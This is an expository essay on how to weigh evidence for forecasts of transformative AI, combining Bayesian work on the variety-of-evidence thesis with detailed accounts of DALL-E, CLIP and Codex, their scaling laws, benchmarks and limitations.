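In the example, the first success was fairly clear evidence for C because a team had only a 20 percent chance of succeeding if C was false. If that chance were 60 percent instead, the first success would have a ratio of 0.84/0.72, or 1.17, and would move her from 15 to only 17 percent. Four successes would have a ratio of 1.62 and move her to 22 percent. The last three would together contribute a factor of 1.39, compared with 1.26 in the original example. Later results matter more when the first was ambiguous, so DALL-E could reasonably move rhezab more than it moved Irpan, because GPT-3 had left rhezab unconvinced.

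A result with a separate cause doesn't repeat earlier evidence, but it may still be weak evidence. Let D be the claim that specialised AI systems can solve long-standing problems in science. Suppose that D has probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false, and that a project succeeds with probability 0.9 if D is true and 0.2 if D is false. The likelihood ratio for its success is then 0.62/0.55, or 1.13. If C and D are conditionally independent given H and given not H, we can multiply this by the ratio of 1.99 for the four earlier successes. The combined ratio is 2.25, which raises the forecaster's probability of H from 26 to 28 percent.

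The success is weak evidence because D is almost as likely without TAI by 2036 as with it. Even certainty about D would raise the odds of TAI by that date by a factor of only 1.2. A forecaster who has already seen one success that depends on C would learn slightly more from a second, which contributes a factor of 1.19, than from this independent success. After two successes that depend on C, the independent success is stronger evidence than a third, which contributes a factor of only 1.05.

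### What philosophers mean by varied evidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is the principle that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Few would deny that this is good advice most of the time, but philosophers disagree about what "varied" means and whether the principle always holds.

One way to approach independence is to ask how the support from several pieces of evidence should add up. *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) starts from basic requirements suggested by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Many of the formulas philosophers use to measure support meet these requirements, but Fitelson argues that further natural constraints rule out all but a very small class. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is convenient here, because the logarithms for two observations add exactly when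 their ratios multiply.

A more common approach is to check whether the evidence came from physically different methods, such as light and electron microscopy. This can mislead. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both kinds of microscope and after fixing the cells in several ways, and biochemists purified it and tested it for years. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon trace the error to a shared technique for preparing the samples, which made the observations much less separate than they looked.

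Evidence for a true hypothesis can have the same weakness. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. The evidence included the substance's chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its response to enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six kinds depended on the same purification method, and that the tests of the time could miss protein making up as much as 5 percent of the sample. Biologists now accept that the substance was DNA, but the six results together were weaker evidence than their number suggested.

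A shared assumption does little harm if it is almost certainly true. Stegenga and Menon give the example of well-established optics, which many instruments rely on. Similarly, GPT-3 and the systems that followed it all ran on digital computers, but nobody doubted that digital computers work. A shared assumption is a problem when it is uncertain, like C, which the successes in the worked example share. Proteins and pictures are very different kinds of data, but success with both could still depend on C.

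If two observations each support H and meet both conditions for conditional independence, the only guarantee is that together they support H more strongly than either does alone. How much more depends on the ratios. Stegenga and Menon also doubt that scientists can usually tell whether the conditions hold, because this requires knowing how probable the observations are together as well as separately. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, since nobody has a long record of comparable successes and failures from which to estimate these probabilities.

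### When less varied evidence is stronger

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis. In their model, a scientist does not know whether an instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is.

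Suppose an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report one time in ten. In the simplest version of the model, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, one positive report has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Two positive reports from separate instruments have a ratio of 3.5 × 3.5, or 12.25, while two from the same instrument have a ratio of 26. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only one time in a hundred, so the second report makes it much more likely that the instrument is reliable, which strengthens the first report. Two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than two from separate instruments whenever the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is more than one half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

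Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that scientists worry about systematic bias, which affects every report in the same way, and rarely about instruments of this sort. When the OPERA experiment seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, physicists suspected an unknown fault in the setup, which would have affected a rerun too. Claveau replaced the randomizer with an instrument that, if unreliable, always gives the same answer. A second report from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the ratio in the example stays at 3.5, whereas two separate instruments still give 12.25. In this model, full independence is always better than full dependence.

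Systematic bias is also the more natural worry about AI results. If a laboratory tends to choose tests that make its systems look better than they are, that tendency will affect its next announcement too. A test run by outsiders is better evidence against this bias than a second impressive score from the same laboratory, which does little to rule it out.

The thesis failed again when Claveau allowed for partial independence, but only for sources that were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. He suggested saving it by restricting it to sources that people have some reason to trust. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later distinguished between using different sources and testing different consequences of the hypothesis. They found that the restricted thesis can also fail, because testing a second consequence can be worse than testing the first one again, even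 with a fairly trustworthy source.

In one of their cases, a source has a 75 percent chance of being reliable. Each of two consequences has a 33 percent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 79 percent, but a second positive report from the same source, on the other consequence, lowers it to 67 percent. Each consequence would probably fail to hold even if the hypothesis were true, so two positive reports suggest that the source is biased towards giving them. The probability of that bias rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after one report and 67 percent after two. If the source had instead reported on the first consequence again, the probability of the hypothesis would have stayed at 79 percent.

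Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Their model also covers the worked example about TAI if C is the shared consequence and each success is a report from a separate source. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to a source that is reliable with probability 0.7 and otherwise gives a positive report two times in three. In this model, testing the same consequence again can provide stronger evidence than testing another only if P(C | H) and P(C | not H) add up to less than 1. They add up to 1.2 in the worked example, so the exception does not arise. Two successes that depend on C have a likelihood ratio of 1.89, while two that depend on separate but otherwise identical claims would have a ratio of 2.51. The independent success based on D was weaker evidence only because D had much less to do with TAI.

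The debate over how to model unreliable evidence has continued. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) found two kinds of inconsistency in Claveau's measure of partial independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information in either earlier model, and it offers a different account of reliability. A biased benchmark usually still contains some information, so neither earlier model fits AI results exactly.

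The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that varied evidence is also valuable because it rules out more rival hypotheses. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* notes that this idea supports the thesis only within a fairly narrow domain, but it is useful for assessing the results of 2020 and 2021. After GPT-3, one rival to C was that scaling works on text because people have already put meaning into it. Another successful text model would not count against that rival, but a network that learned well from pixels would make it less plausible, even if its design was almost identical to GPT-3's.

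### What to ask about each result

A new system may share GPT-3's network design, kind of training data or laboratory, and these similarities matter to different degrees. A forecaster should discount the system's success to the extent that the same uncertain claim explains both that success and GPT-3's. If the system depended on data or methods that GPT-3 did not have, the forecaster should discount its success less, but should also hesitate to cite it as another success for GPT-3's approach.

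She also needs to know which claim the result supports, because the result can't shift her estimate more than learning that the claim is true would. The scaling claim, the generality claim and the pace claim could each be C in the calculation, with different values for P(C | H) and P(C | not H). For example, someone who thinks computation is the main obstacle to TAI will find the scaling claim highly relevant. Someone who expects TAI to need several new ideas may care more about how quickly researchers solve problems with methods designed for those problems.

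Finally, she needs to estimate how surprising the result was beforehand, meaning how probable success was if the claim is false. In the example, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the first ratio from 1.58 to 1.17. Earlier systems are the best guide to this probability. If a smaller or older model had already come close, success was likely whether or not the claim was true. Forecasts written in advance also help, provided she knows what the forecasters had already accepted. Kokotajlo found DALL-E unsurprising because he had seen GPT-3 and Image GPT. His lack of surprise shows how much he had already learned from those two systems, but it is weak evidence of how likely DALL-E would have been if the scaling claim were false.

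## DALL-E and CLIP: the GPT-3 approach applied to images

### Scaling laws outside language

In October 2020, between GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI researchers tested whether scaling laws hold for data other than text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, short videos, captioned images and mathematics problems. Like GPT-3, the transformers were trained to predict the next token. For small images, the tokens were the red, green and blue values of each pixel, row by row.

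In each of these domains the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and the other three symbols are constants that differ between kinds of data. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the randomness of the data, since even a perfect model could not predict every speck in a photograph. They call the other term the reducible loss and interpret it as how far the model is from a perfect one.

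For images that follow a caption, a model with N parameters had a loss of about

L(N) = 2.0 + (5,100 / N)^0.16

in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Doubling the parameters cuts the reducible loss by about 10 percent. The figure for text was about 5 percent of the whole loss, but the comparison is loose because the text formula has no constant. Even with results from GPT-3, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate one.

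A reader in October 2020 could have applied this formula to a model of DALL-E's eventual size. Going from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters lowers the reducible loss from 0.14 to 0.10, and the total loss from 2.14 to 2.10. DALL-E used different tokens, so the numbers would not have carried over exactly. The reader could also have inferred very little about the pictures from them, because nobody knew whether a model with a 2 percent lower loss would be able to draw a radish walking a dog.

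Henighan and colleagues also used the fits to estimate how much computation a nearly perfect image model would need. To bring the reducible loss down to one nat per image, a model of 8 × 8 pixel images would need about 1,900 petaflop/s-days, roughly half of what GPT-3 used. For 16 × 16 images the estimate was 17 billion petaflop/s-days, and for 32 × 32 images it was 2.7 × 10^26, about 7 × 10^22 times GPT-3's computation. The trend could therefore continue while a perfect model remained hopelessly out of reach. These are very long extrapolations, and Henighan and colleagues did not think that anyone needs a perfect model of images for practical purposes.

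They also fine-tuned the image models to classify photographs, and the larger models kept getting better at this even where the loss on generating images had nearly stopped falling. A flattening loss curve therefore does not have to mean that a model has stopped learning anything useful. The results for the mathematics models were less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than any in training, but only as much as their better performance on ordinary problems would suggest, so size gave no extra help in going beyond the training data.

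OpenAI had built Image GPT before DALL-E, but users couldn't tell it what to draw. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) describes DALL-E as showing that users can control what a model draws with a text prompt.

### How DALL-E makes a picture

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes DALL-E. Four of the eight people who wrote it had also worked on the October scaling paper.

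Predicting raw pixels would have been impractical at the size they wanted. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, and a transformer would need an enormous amount of memory to handle a sequence that long. It would also spend much of its capacity on fine detail in neighbouring pixels and less on the shapes that make an object recognisable. DALL-E gets around both problems by compressing images first:

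1. A separate network called a discrete autoencoder learns to compress images. Its encoder turns an image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each of which is one of 8,192 possible symbols. Its decoder turns such a grid back into an image. The sequence becomes 192 times shorter, but some detail disappears, such as the texture of fur or the writing on a shop.
2. A transformer with 12 billion parameters trains on sequences that consist of a caption, up to 256 text tokens long, and then the 1,024 tokens of the image. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it.
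3. To make a new picture, a program gives the transformer a caption and samples 1,024 image tokens, one after another. The decoder turns them into an image.
4. The program does this 512 times for the same caption. CLIP then scores how well each image matches the caption, and the program keeps the best.

The training data were 250 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Apart from the compression, this is GPT-3's method with a second kind of token, but making it work took a lot of engineering. To save memory, Ramesh and colleagues stored most numbers with 16 bits, and above a billion parameters some of the numbers used in training became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The standard remedy worked for language models of the same size but failed here, so the team had to scale these numbers separately for each block of the network. They called solving this problem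 the most challenging part of the project.

The main test used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Groups of five people compared an image from DALL-E with one from DF-GAN, a leading earlier system that had trained on this dataset. The majority chose DALL-E's image as more realistic 90.0 percent of the time and as the better match for the caption 93.3 percent of the time. DALL-E's training data contained none of the MS-COCO captions but did contain about 21 percent of the test images. Removing those images from the test did not significantly change the automatic scores.

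DALL-E's images in this human comparison were the ones CLIP ranked best out of 512 candidates. Nearly all the samples in the paper were chosen the same way, and none were picked by hand. Automatic scores for image quality rose as CLIP had more candidates to choose from, but more slowly after about 32. Readers therefore saw much better images than DALL-E would typically produce on one attempt. The comparison also tested DALL-E and CLIP together, which is a reason not to count them as two separate successes.

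DALL-E did badly on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with detailed descriptions. The usual automatic score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. DALL-E's FID on CUB was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best earlier system, whereas on MS-COCO it was within 2 points. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model without fine-tuning would tend to do poorly on such specialised data.

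DALL-E could combine concepts that rarely occur together, as in a tapir made of an accordion, but not reliably. For a caption about a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals, and sometimes drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

### How CLIP works

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) aimed to repeat in computer vision what GPT-3 and its predecessors had done for text. The standard practice in vision was still to train on hand-labelled images, above all ImageNet, whose usual training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained this way can only choose among the classes it was trained on. Radford and colleagues instead collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text.

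The CLIP researchers first tried something close to GPT-3's training task, with a transformer that predicted an image's caption word by word. A much simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Replacing word prediction with a contrastive objective, in which the model only has to match images to their captions, made the simple model another four times as efficient.

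CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. To measure how similar the image and the text are, CLIP scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Training raises this similarity for real pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones.

Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by a factor that the model also learns. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

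L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(s_ii) / Σⱼ e^(s_ij) ) + ln( e^(s_ii) / Σⱼ e^(s_ji) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these made-up values of s:

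| | "a dog on a beach" | "my new bicycle" | "pizza for dinner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Photo of the pizza | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For the photo of the dog, the right caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.84. The right caption for the bicycle also gets 0.84, and the one for the pizza gets 0.67. Down the columns, the right photos for the three captions get probabilities of 0.71, 0.91 and 0.67. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these six probabilities, which is 0.27. If CLIP gave every pair the same score, each probability would be one third and the loss would be 1.10.

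CLIP's training batches contained 32,768 image-caption pairs, so it had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones. This is hard to do without recognising much of what is in the picture, but it doesn't require predicting the caption's exact wording.

The same procedure turns CLIP into a classifier without further training. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. The wording matters, much as it does for GPT-3. ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Using captions instead of class names alone, and averaging over 80 different wordings, raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 5 percentage points.

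### What CLIP could and could not do

CLIP classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet test images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on all 1.28 million of them. The best system at the time scored 88.4 percent. An earlier zero-shot attempt, Visual N-Grams in 2017, had reached 11.5 percent, but training CLIP probably used more than a thousand times as much computation, so better ideas may not account for most of the improvement. Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on the same dataset as Visual N-Grams, and it matched that model's ImageNet accuracy within one day on a single GPU.

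A broader comparison, on 27 datasets, tested CLIP against a simple classifier that used the features of a ResNet-50 and trained on the labelled examples of each dataset. CLIP did better on 16 of the 27 without using those examples. It was more than 20 percentage points ahead on types of food and models of car, and more than 10 behind on species of flower and types of aircraft. Across 36 datasets, the average error of five CLIP models fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as computation increased 44-fold. Results on individual tasks were much more erratic, as they had been for GPT-3.

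CLIP also lost less accuracy than earlier systems on unfamiliar kinds of images. Networks trained on ImageNet become much less accurate on sketches, paintings, or objects photographed from odd angles. On seven test sets of such images, CLIP models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these test sets. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, a gain they equated with three years of progress on that benchmark. Average accuracy on the other seven test sets fell slightly.

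CLIP did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising traffic signs and counting objects. On estimating the distance to the nearest car, it could be close to guessing. It read printed text well but got only 88 percent of handwritten digits right on MNIST, an old and easy dataset. A simple statistical model working on raw pixels does better. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in their training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning, and instead "tries to circumvent the problem" by training on so much data that few inputs are unfamiliar.

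CLIP also learned inefficiently. It saw 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one per second. On a test with 37 breeds of cat and dog, it got 93.5 percent right, while five human volunteers averaged 54 percent. But the volunteers' average rose to 76 percent after they saw one example of each breed, whereas CLIP tended to get worse when the researchers replaced its captions with a few labelled examples.

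Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match, without task-specific training, the average performance of the best specialised systems, which they called infeasible on the hardware of the time. They also admitted that their 27 datasets were a somewhat haphazard collection and that they had repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on these kinds of test while developing it. This probably made CLIP look better in the comparison with ResNet-50, but not by enough to explain its 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

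### How much GPT-3 had already shown

DALL-E came from the same laboratory as GPT-3 and used the same design, training task and strategy of collecting very large amounts of data from the web. It was about one fifteenth of GPT-3's size, so it is not evidence about whether the trends continue beyond GPT-3. It does support the claim that the approach is general, but Image GPT and the October scaling paper had already provided evidence for this. A forecaster who knew that earlier work would have thought DALL-E likely to succeed, and would have been surprised mostly by how good the pictures looked given the model's loss.

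One alternative explanation of GPT-3 is that scaling works on text because people have already put the meaning into it. DALL-E and CLIP don't rule this out, because both also trained on text, and CLIP learned by matching images to captions. Stronger evidence against it comes from Henighan and colleagues, who trained models on images alone and found that larger ones were steadily better at classification. Hardly anyone in the timelines discussions of early 2021 cited this work, perhaps because its 32 × 32 pixel images were unimpressive.

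CLIP has less in common with GPT-3 than DALL-E does. OpenAI trained both CLIP and GPT-3 at large scale on data from the web, but CLIP did not learn by predicting the next token. It also did not need a transformer to process images. Five of the eight CLIP models used a ResNet, an older type of network, for this, although transformers were about three times as efficient. The main similarity between CLIP and GPT-3 is the bet that a huge amount of varied web data can replace labelled examples.

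If that bet is the uncertain claim, CLIP's success still shares a cause with GPT-3's, and a forecaster should discount CLIP as evidence much as in the worked example on repeated successes. The discount should be smaller than for DALL-E because CLIP's success was less certain in advance. The previous zero-shot record on ImageNet was poor, and others had tried similar training only on small datasets.

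CLIP is evidence against the claim that GPT-3's method carries over to images unchanged. The researchers tried a very similar method, and it was about twelve times less efficient than the one they ended up using. It might have worked with enough computation. But anyone basing a timeline on scaling has to estimate when that much computation will become affordable, and a factor of twelve could move the date by years.

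### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP's accuracy on sketches and other unfamiliar images was the result that looked most like general understanding. Later studies took it apart.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the use of language in training, the use of captions at test time, and the contrastive objective. In one experiment, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained one model on these captions and another on the ordinary labels, using the same images. The model trained on captions was no more robust. Only a more varied set of training images made a large difference. Language helped indirectly, because it let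 researchers use varied images without having anyone label them.

This left open whether CLIP had learned general features from varied images or had simply been trained on images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public dataset similar to OpenAI's. They removed the 8.3 million images that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet does, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50 to 45 percent. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14 percent. Near-copies of the test images therefore could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

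But the remaining data still contained many other sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), who included some of the same researchers, sorted LAION by style. They found that about 12 million images, at least 6 percent of a dataset pruned by the 2023 method, were still drawings, paintings and the like. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural photographs, and it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings. They concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

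"Illusion" slightly overstates the case. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog, for example, after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Models trained only on photographs were 19.5 percent accurate on sketches. Training on a variety of styles, but with no sketches of the tested classes, raised accuracy to 36.9 percent. Including sketches of those classes raised it to 44.3 percent, which served as the upper limit. In this case, CLIP got about 70 percent of the possible gain by combining things it had learned separately, but the study describes the ability overall as weak and dependent on what else is in the training data.

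The term "zero-shot" has also been questioned. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 common tests appear in five training datasets. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern held when they removed training images similar to the test images. All the models, including those trained on OpenAI's private data, did much worse on a new test of rare concepts.

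If anything, these findings support the claim that large networks do well wherever there is a lot of data, and they show how much data that takes. But they weaken the inference from CLIP to AGI. A forecaster who shortened her timelines in 2021 because she read the robustness results as a sign that networks were starting to handle truly new situations should have partly reversed that update by 2024. Radford and colleagues had already explained the MNIST failure in much the same way in the CLIP paper's limitations section, so a forecaster who had read it would have had less to reverse.

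### Image generation after DALL-E

DALL-E's method was dominant only briefly. At first, other systems followed it closely. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes CogView as a similar combination of image compression and a GPT-style model of text and images. One weakness of the method was its speed. The model has to produce its tokens one at a time, and a single image could take 30 seconds. A later system, MaskGIT, kept the transformer but dropped the strict left-to-right order so that it could fill in many tokens at once.

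In 2022, OpenAI moved away from the GPT-3 approach with DALL-E 2, which is based on diffusion models and CLIP, according to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023). Its images were more realistic and had a higher resolution than the original DALL-E's. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a caption. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues called the diffusion model Stable Diffusion the de facto standard for generating images from text, and CLIP the de facto standard for zero-shot image recognition. CLIP and the original DALL-E both date from January 2021, but CLIP, which differed more from GPT-3, stayed in use longer.

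Predicting tokens still worked, however. Google's Parti, also from 2022, generated images this way, as DALL-E had. According to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, Parti had the best FID score on MS-COCO of all the text-to-image models compared, at 7.23 without fine-tuning. Diffusion became the preferred method for its mixture of quality, speed and convenience, but the scaling trend had not broken.

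In March 2025 OpenAI partly returned to the original DALL-E's approach. It described the new image generator in GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each part of an image from what came before. OpenAI published few details of the design. Diffusion remained common elsewhere into 2026, but by then many diffusion systems used a transformer to remove the noise.

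So the generality claim held up well for the transformer and for training on web data, and less well for next-token prediction. How much this matters for timelines depends on how hard it is to replace a training task that turns out to be second best. For images it was not very hard. DALL-E 2 appeared fifteen months after DALL-E, from a team that again included Ramesh, though the team could draw on several years of others' diffusion research. A forecaster who expects most domains to be like images can treat an occasional change of method as a short delay. But images are an easy case, because the web has hundreds of millions of captioned examples and anyone can judge the results at a glance.

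## Codex: a GPT model trained on program code

Like captioned pictures, program code is plentiful on the web, and a computer can test it by running it. GPT-3 could already write simple Python functions from a description, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how much further training on code improves GPT models.

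### How OpenAI made Codex

The training data came from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public projects. It then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB.

Chen and colleagues continued training GPT models of several sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of this code. In this stage, which they called fine-tuning, the models kept predicting the next token, as they had with ordinary text, rather than learning one task from labelled examples. For the largest model, this stage took about as much computation as the original training.

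Codex needed almost no redesign, whereas DALL-E had needed a way to compress images and CLIP a new training task. The main change was to the vocabulary. Python programs contain long runs of spaces, which GPT-3's tokens represent inefficiently, so the team added tokens for runs of different lengths. This reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30 percent.

### HumanEval and pass@k

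Earlier tests of code-writing models often compared a program word by word with a reference solution. But programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing a single character can change what a program does. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by their overlap with the reference solutions, wrong programs often scored as well as right ones.

OpenAI tested Codex by running the programs it wrote for HumanEval, a new set of 164 problems. The problems were written by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description in English of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, 7.7 on average. The largest Codex model succeeded on 90 percent of attempts at an easy problem,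 adding 1 to every number in a list. It succeeded on 17 percent of attempts at adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and on 0.5 percent at undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

The score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

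pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them work. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five programs, and in 3 of them both programs fail. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70 percent, and pass@1 is 40 percent. Calculating pass@2 from the 40 percent success rate, as 1 − 0.6², gives 64 percent. Estimates made this way are too low on average because they allow for picking the same failed program twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem and values of k up to 100.

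### What Codex could do

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, before training on code | 12 billion | 0% | – |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The Codex paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of these results, 11.4 percent for GPT-J's pass@1 and 70.2 percent for the largest Codex model's pass@100.

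GPT-J, an open model from 2021, helps separate the effect of data from the effect of size. Its training data were mostly ordinary text, but 8 percent was code from GitHub. With half as many parameters as the GPT model in the first row, it solved more than a tenth of the problems on the first attempt. A Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-J matched it. Later models show a similar pattern. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports first-attempt scores of 23.7 percent for the general-purpose LLaMA-65B and 36.0 percent for the code-trained Code-LLaMA-13B. By then the best open model in the survey's comparison had reached 69.5 percent.

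The scores for 100 attempts depend on using HumanEval's tests to identify a correct attempt, but a programmer using Codex usually has no such tests. Chen and colleagues also trained a version, Codex-S, on tens of thousands of correctly solved problems. It solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5 percent with 100 attempts and the tests to choose between them. It solved 44.5 percent when the choice among the 100 was instead the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. DALL-E's published pictures had a similar advantage, since CLIP had chosen them from 512 candidates.

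Codex also followed a scaling law. Its loss on Python code it had not seen was about

L(N) = (N / 59,200,000)^−0.13

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters cuts this loss by about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier formula for text. The pass rates rose smoothly with size too, without the sudden jump that GPT-3 had shown in arithmetic. This was a modest addition to what forecasters knew, because GPT-3 had left it unclear how a lower loss translates into useful abilities. For short Python functions, at least, they could now extrapolate the ability itself.

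Codex did badly on harder problems. The largest model solved about 4 percent of introductory programming-contest questions on the first attempt and 0.02 percent of competition-level ones. It had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer sees in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to beat it on HumanEval.

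OpenAI also tested how well Codex handles longer instructions. It wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex for functions that performed several in a row. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five more operations would make success between 32 and 243 times less likely. A person who can combine two such steps can usually combine ten. Codex also mixed up which operation applied to which variable, much as DALL-E had put the hedgehog's sweater on the dog.

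When the existing code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even if the instructions asked for correct code. This gap grew as the models got larger. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way would tend to follow bad code with more bad code, and a larger model may be better at recognising the mistakes.

### Whether learning English helped with Python

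HumanEval's problems are in English, so Chen and colleagues expected a model that already knew English to have an advantage. To their surprise, models that started from a pretrained GPT model learned faster but performed no better than models trained only on code. They suggested that the lack of improvement might be due to the large size of the code dataset.

Five months earlier, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, had measured this effect. They trained some transformers on Python alone and others on ordinary text first and then on Python, and they varied the size of the model and the amount of Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

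D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python the model trained on, and N is the number of parameters. D_T and D_F are measured in characters. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, and its knowledge of text was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times as much Python. The formula gives nearly 500 times, so it is only a rough guide to any single case.

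The amount transferred grows much more slowly than the amount of Python, so it matters less and less. For a model of Codex's size, the formula gives:

| Python available (characters) | Equivalent gained from text | Gain relative to Python available |
|---|---|---|
| 159 million | 3.9 billion | 24 times |
| 1.59 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 times |
| 15.9 billion | 8.8 billion | 0.55 times |
| 159 billion (about Codex's dataset) | 13 billion | 0.08 times |

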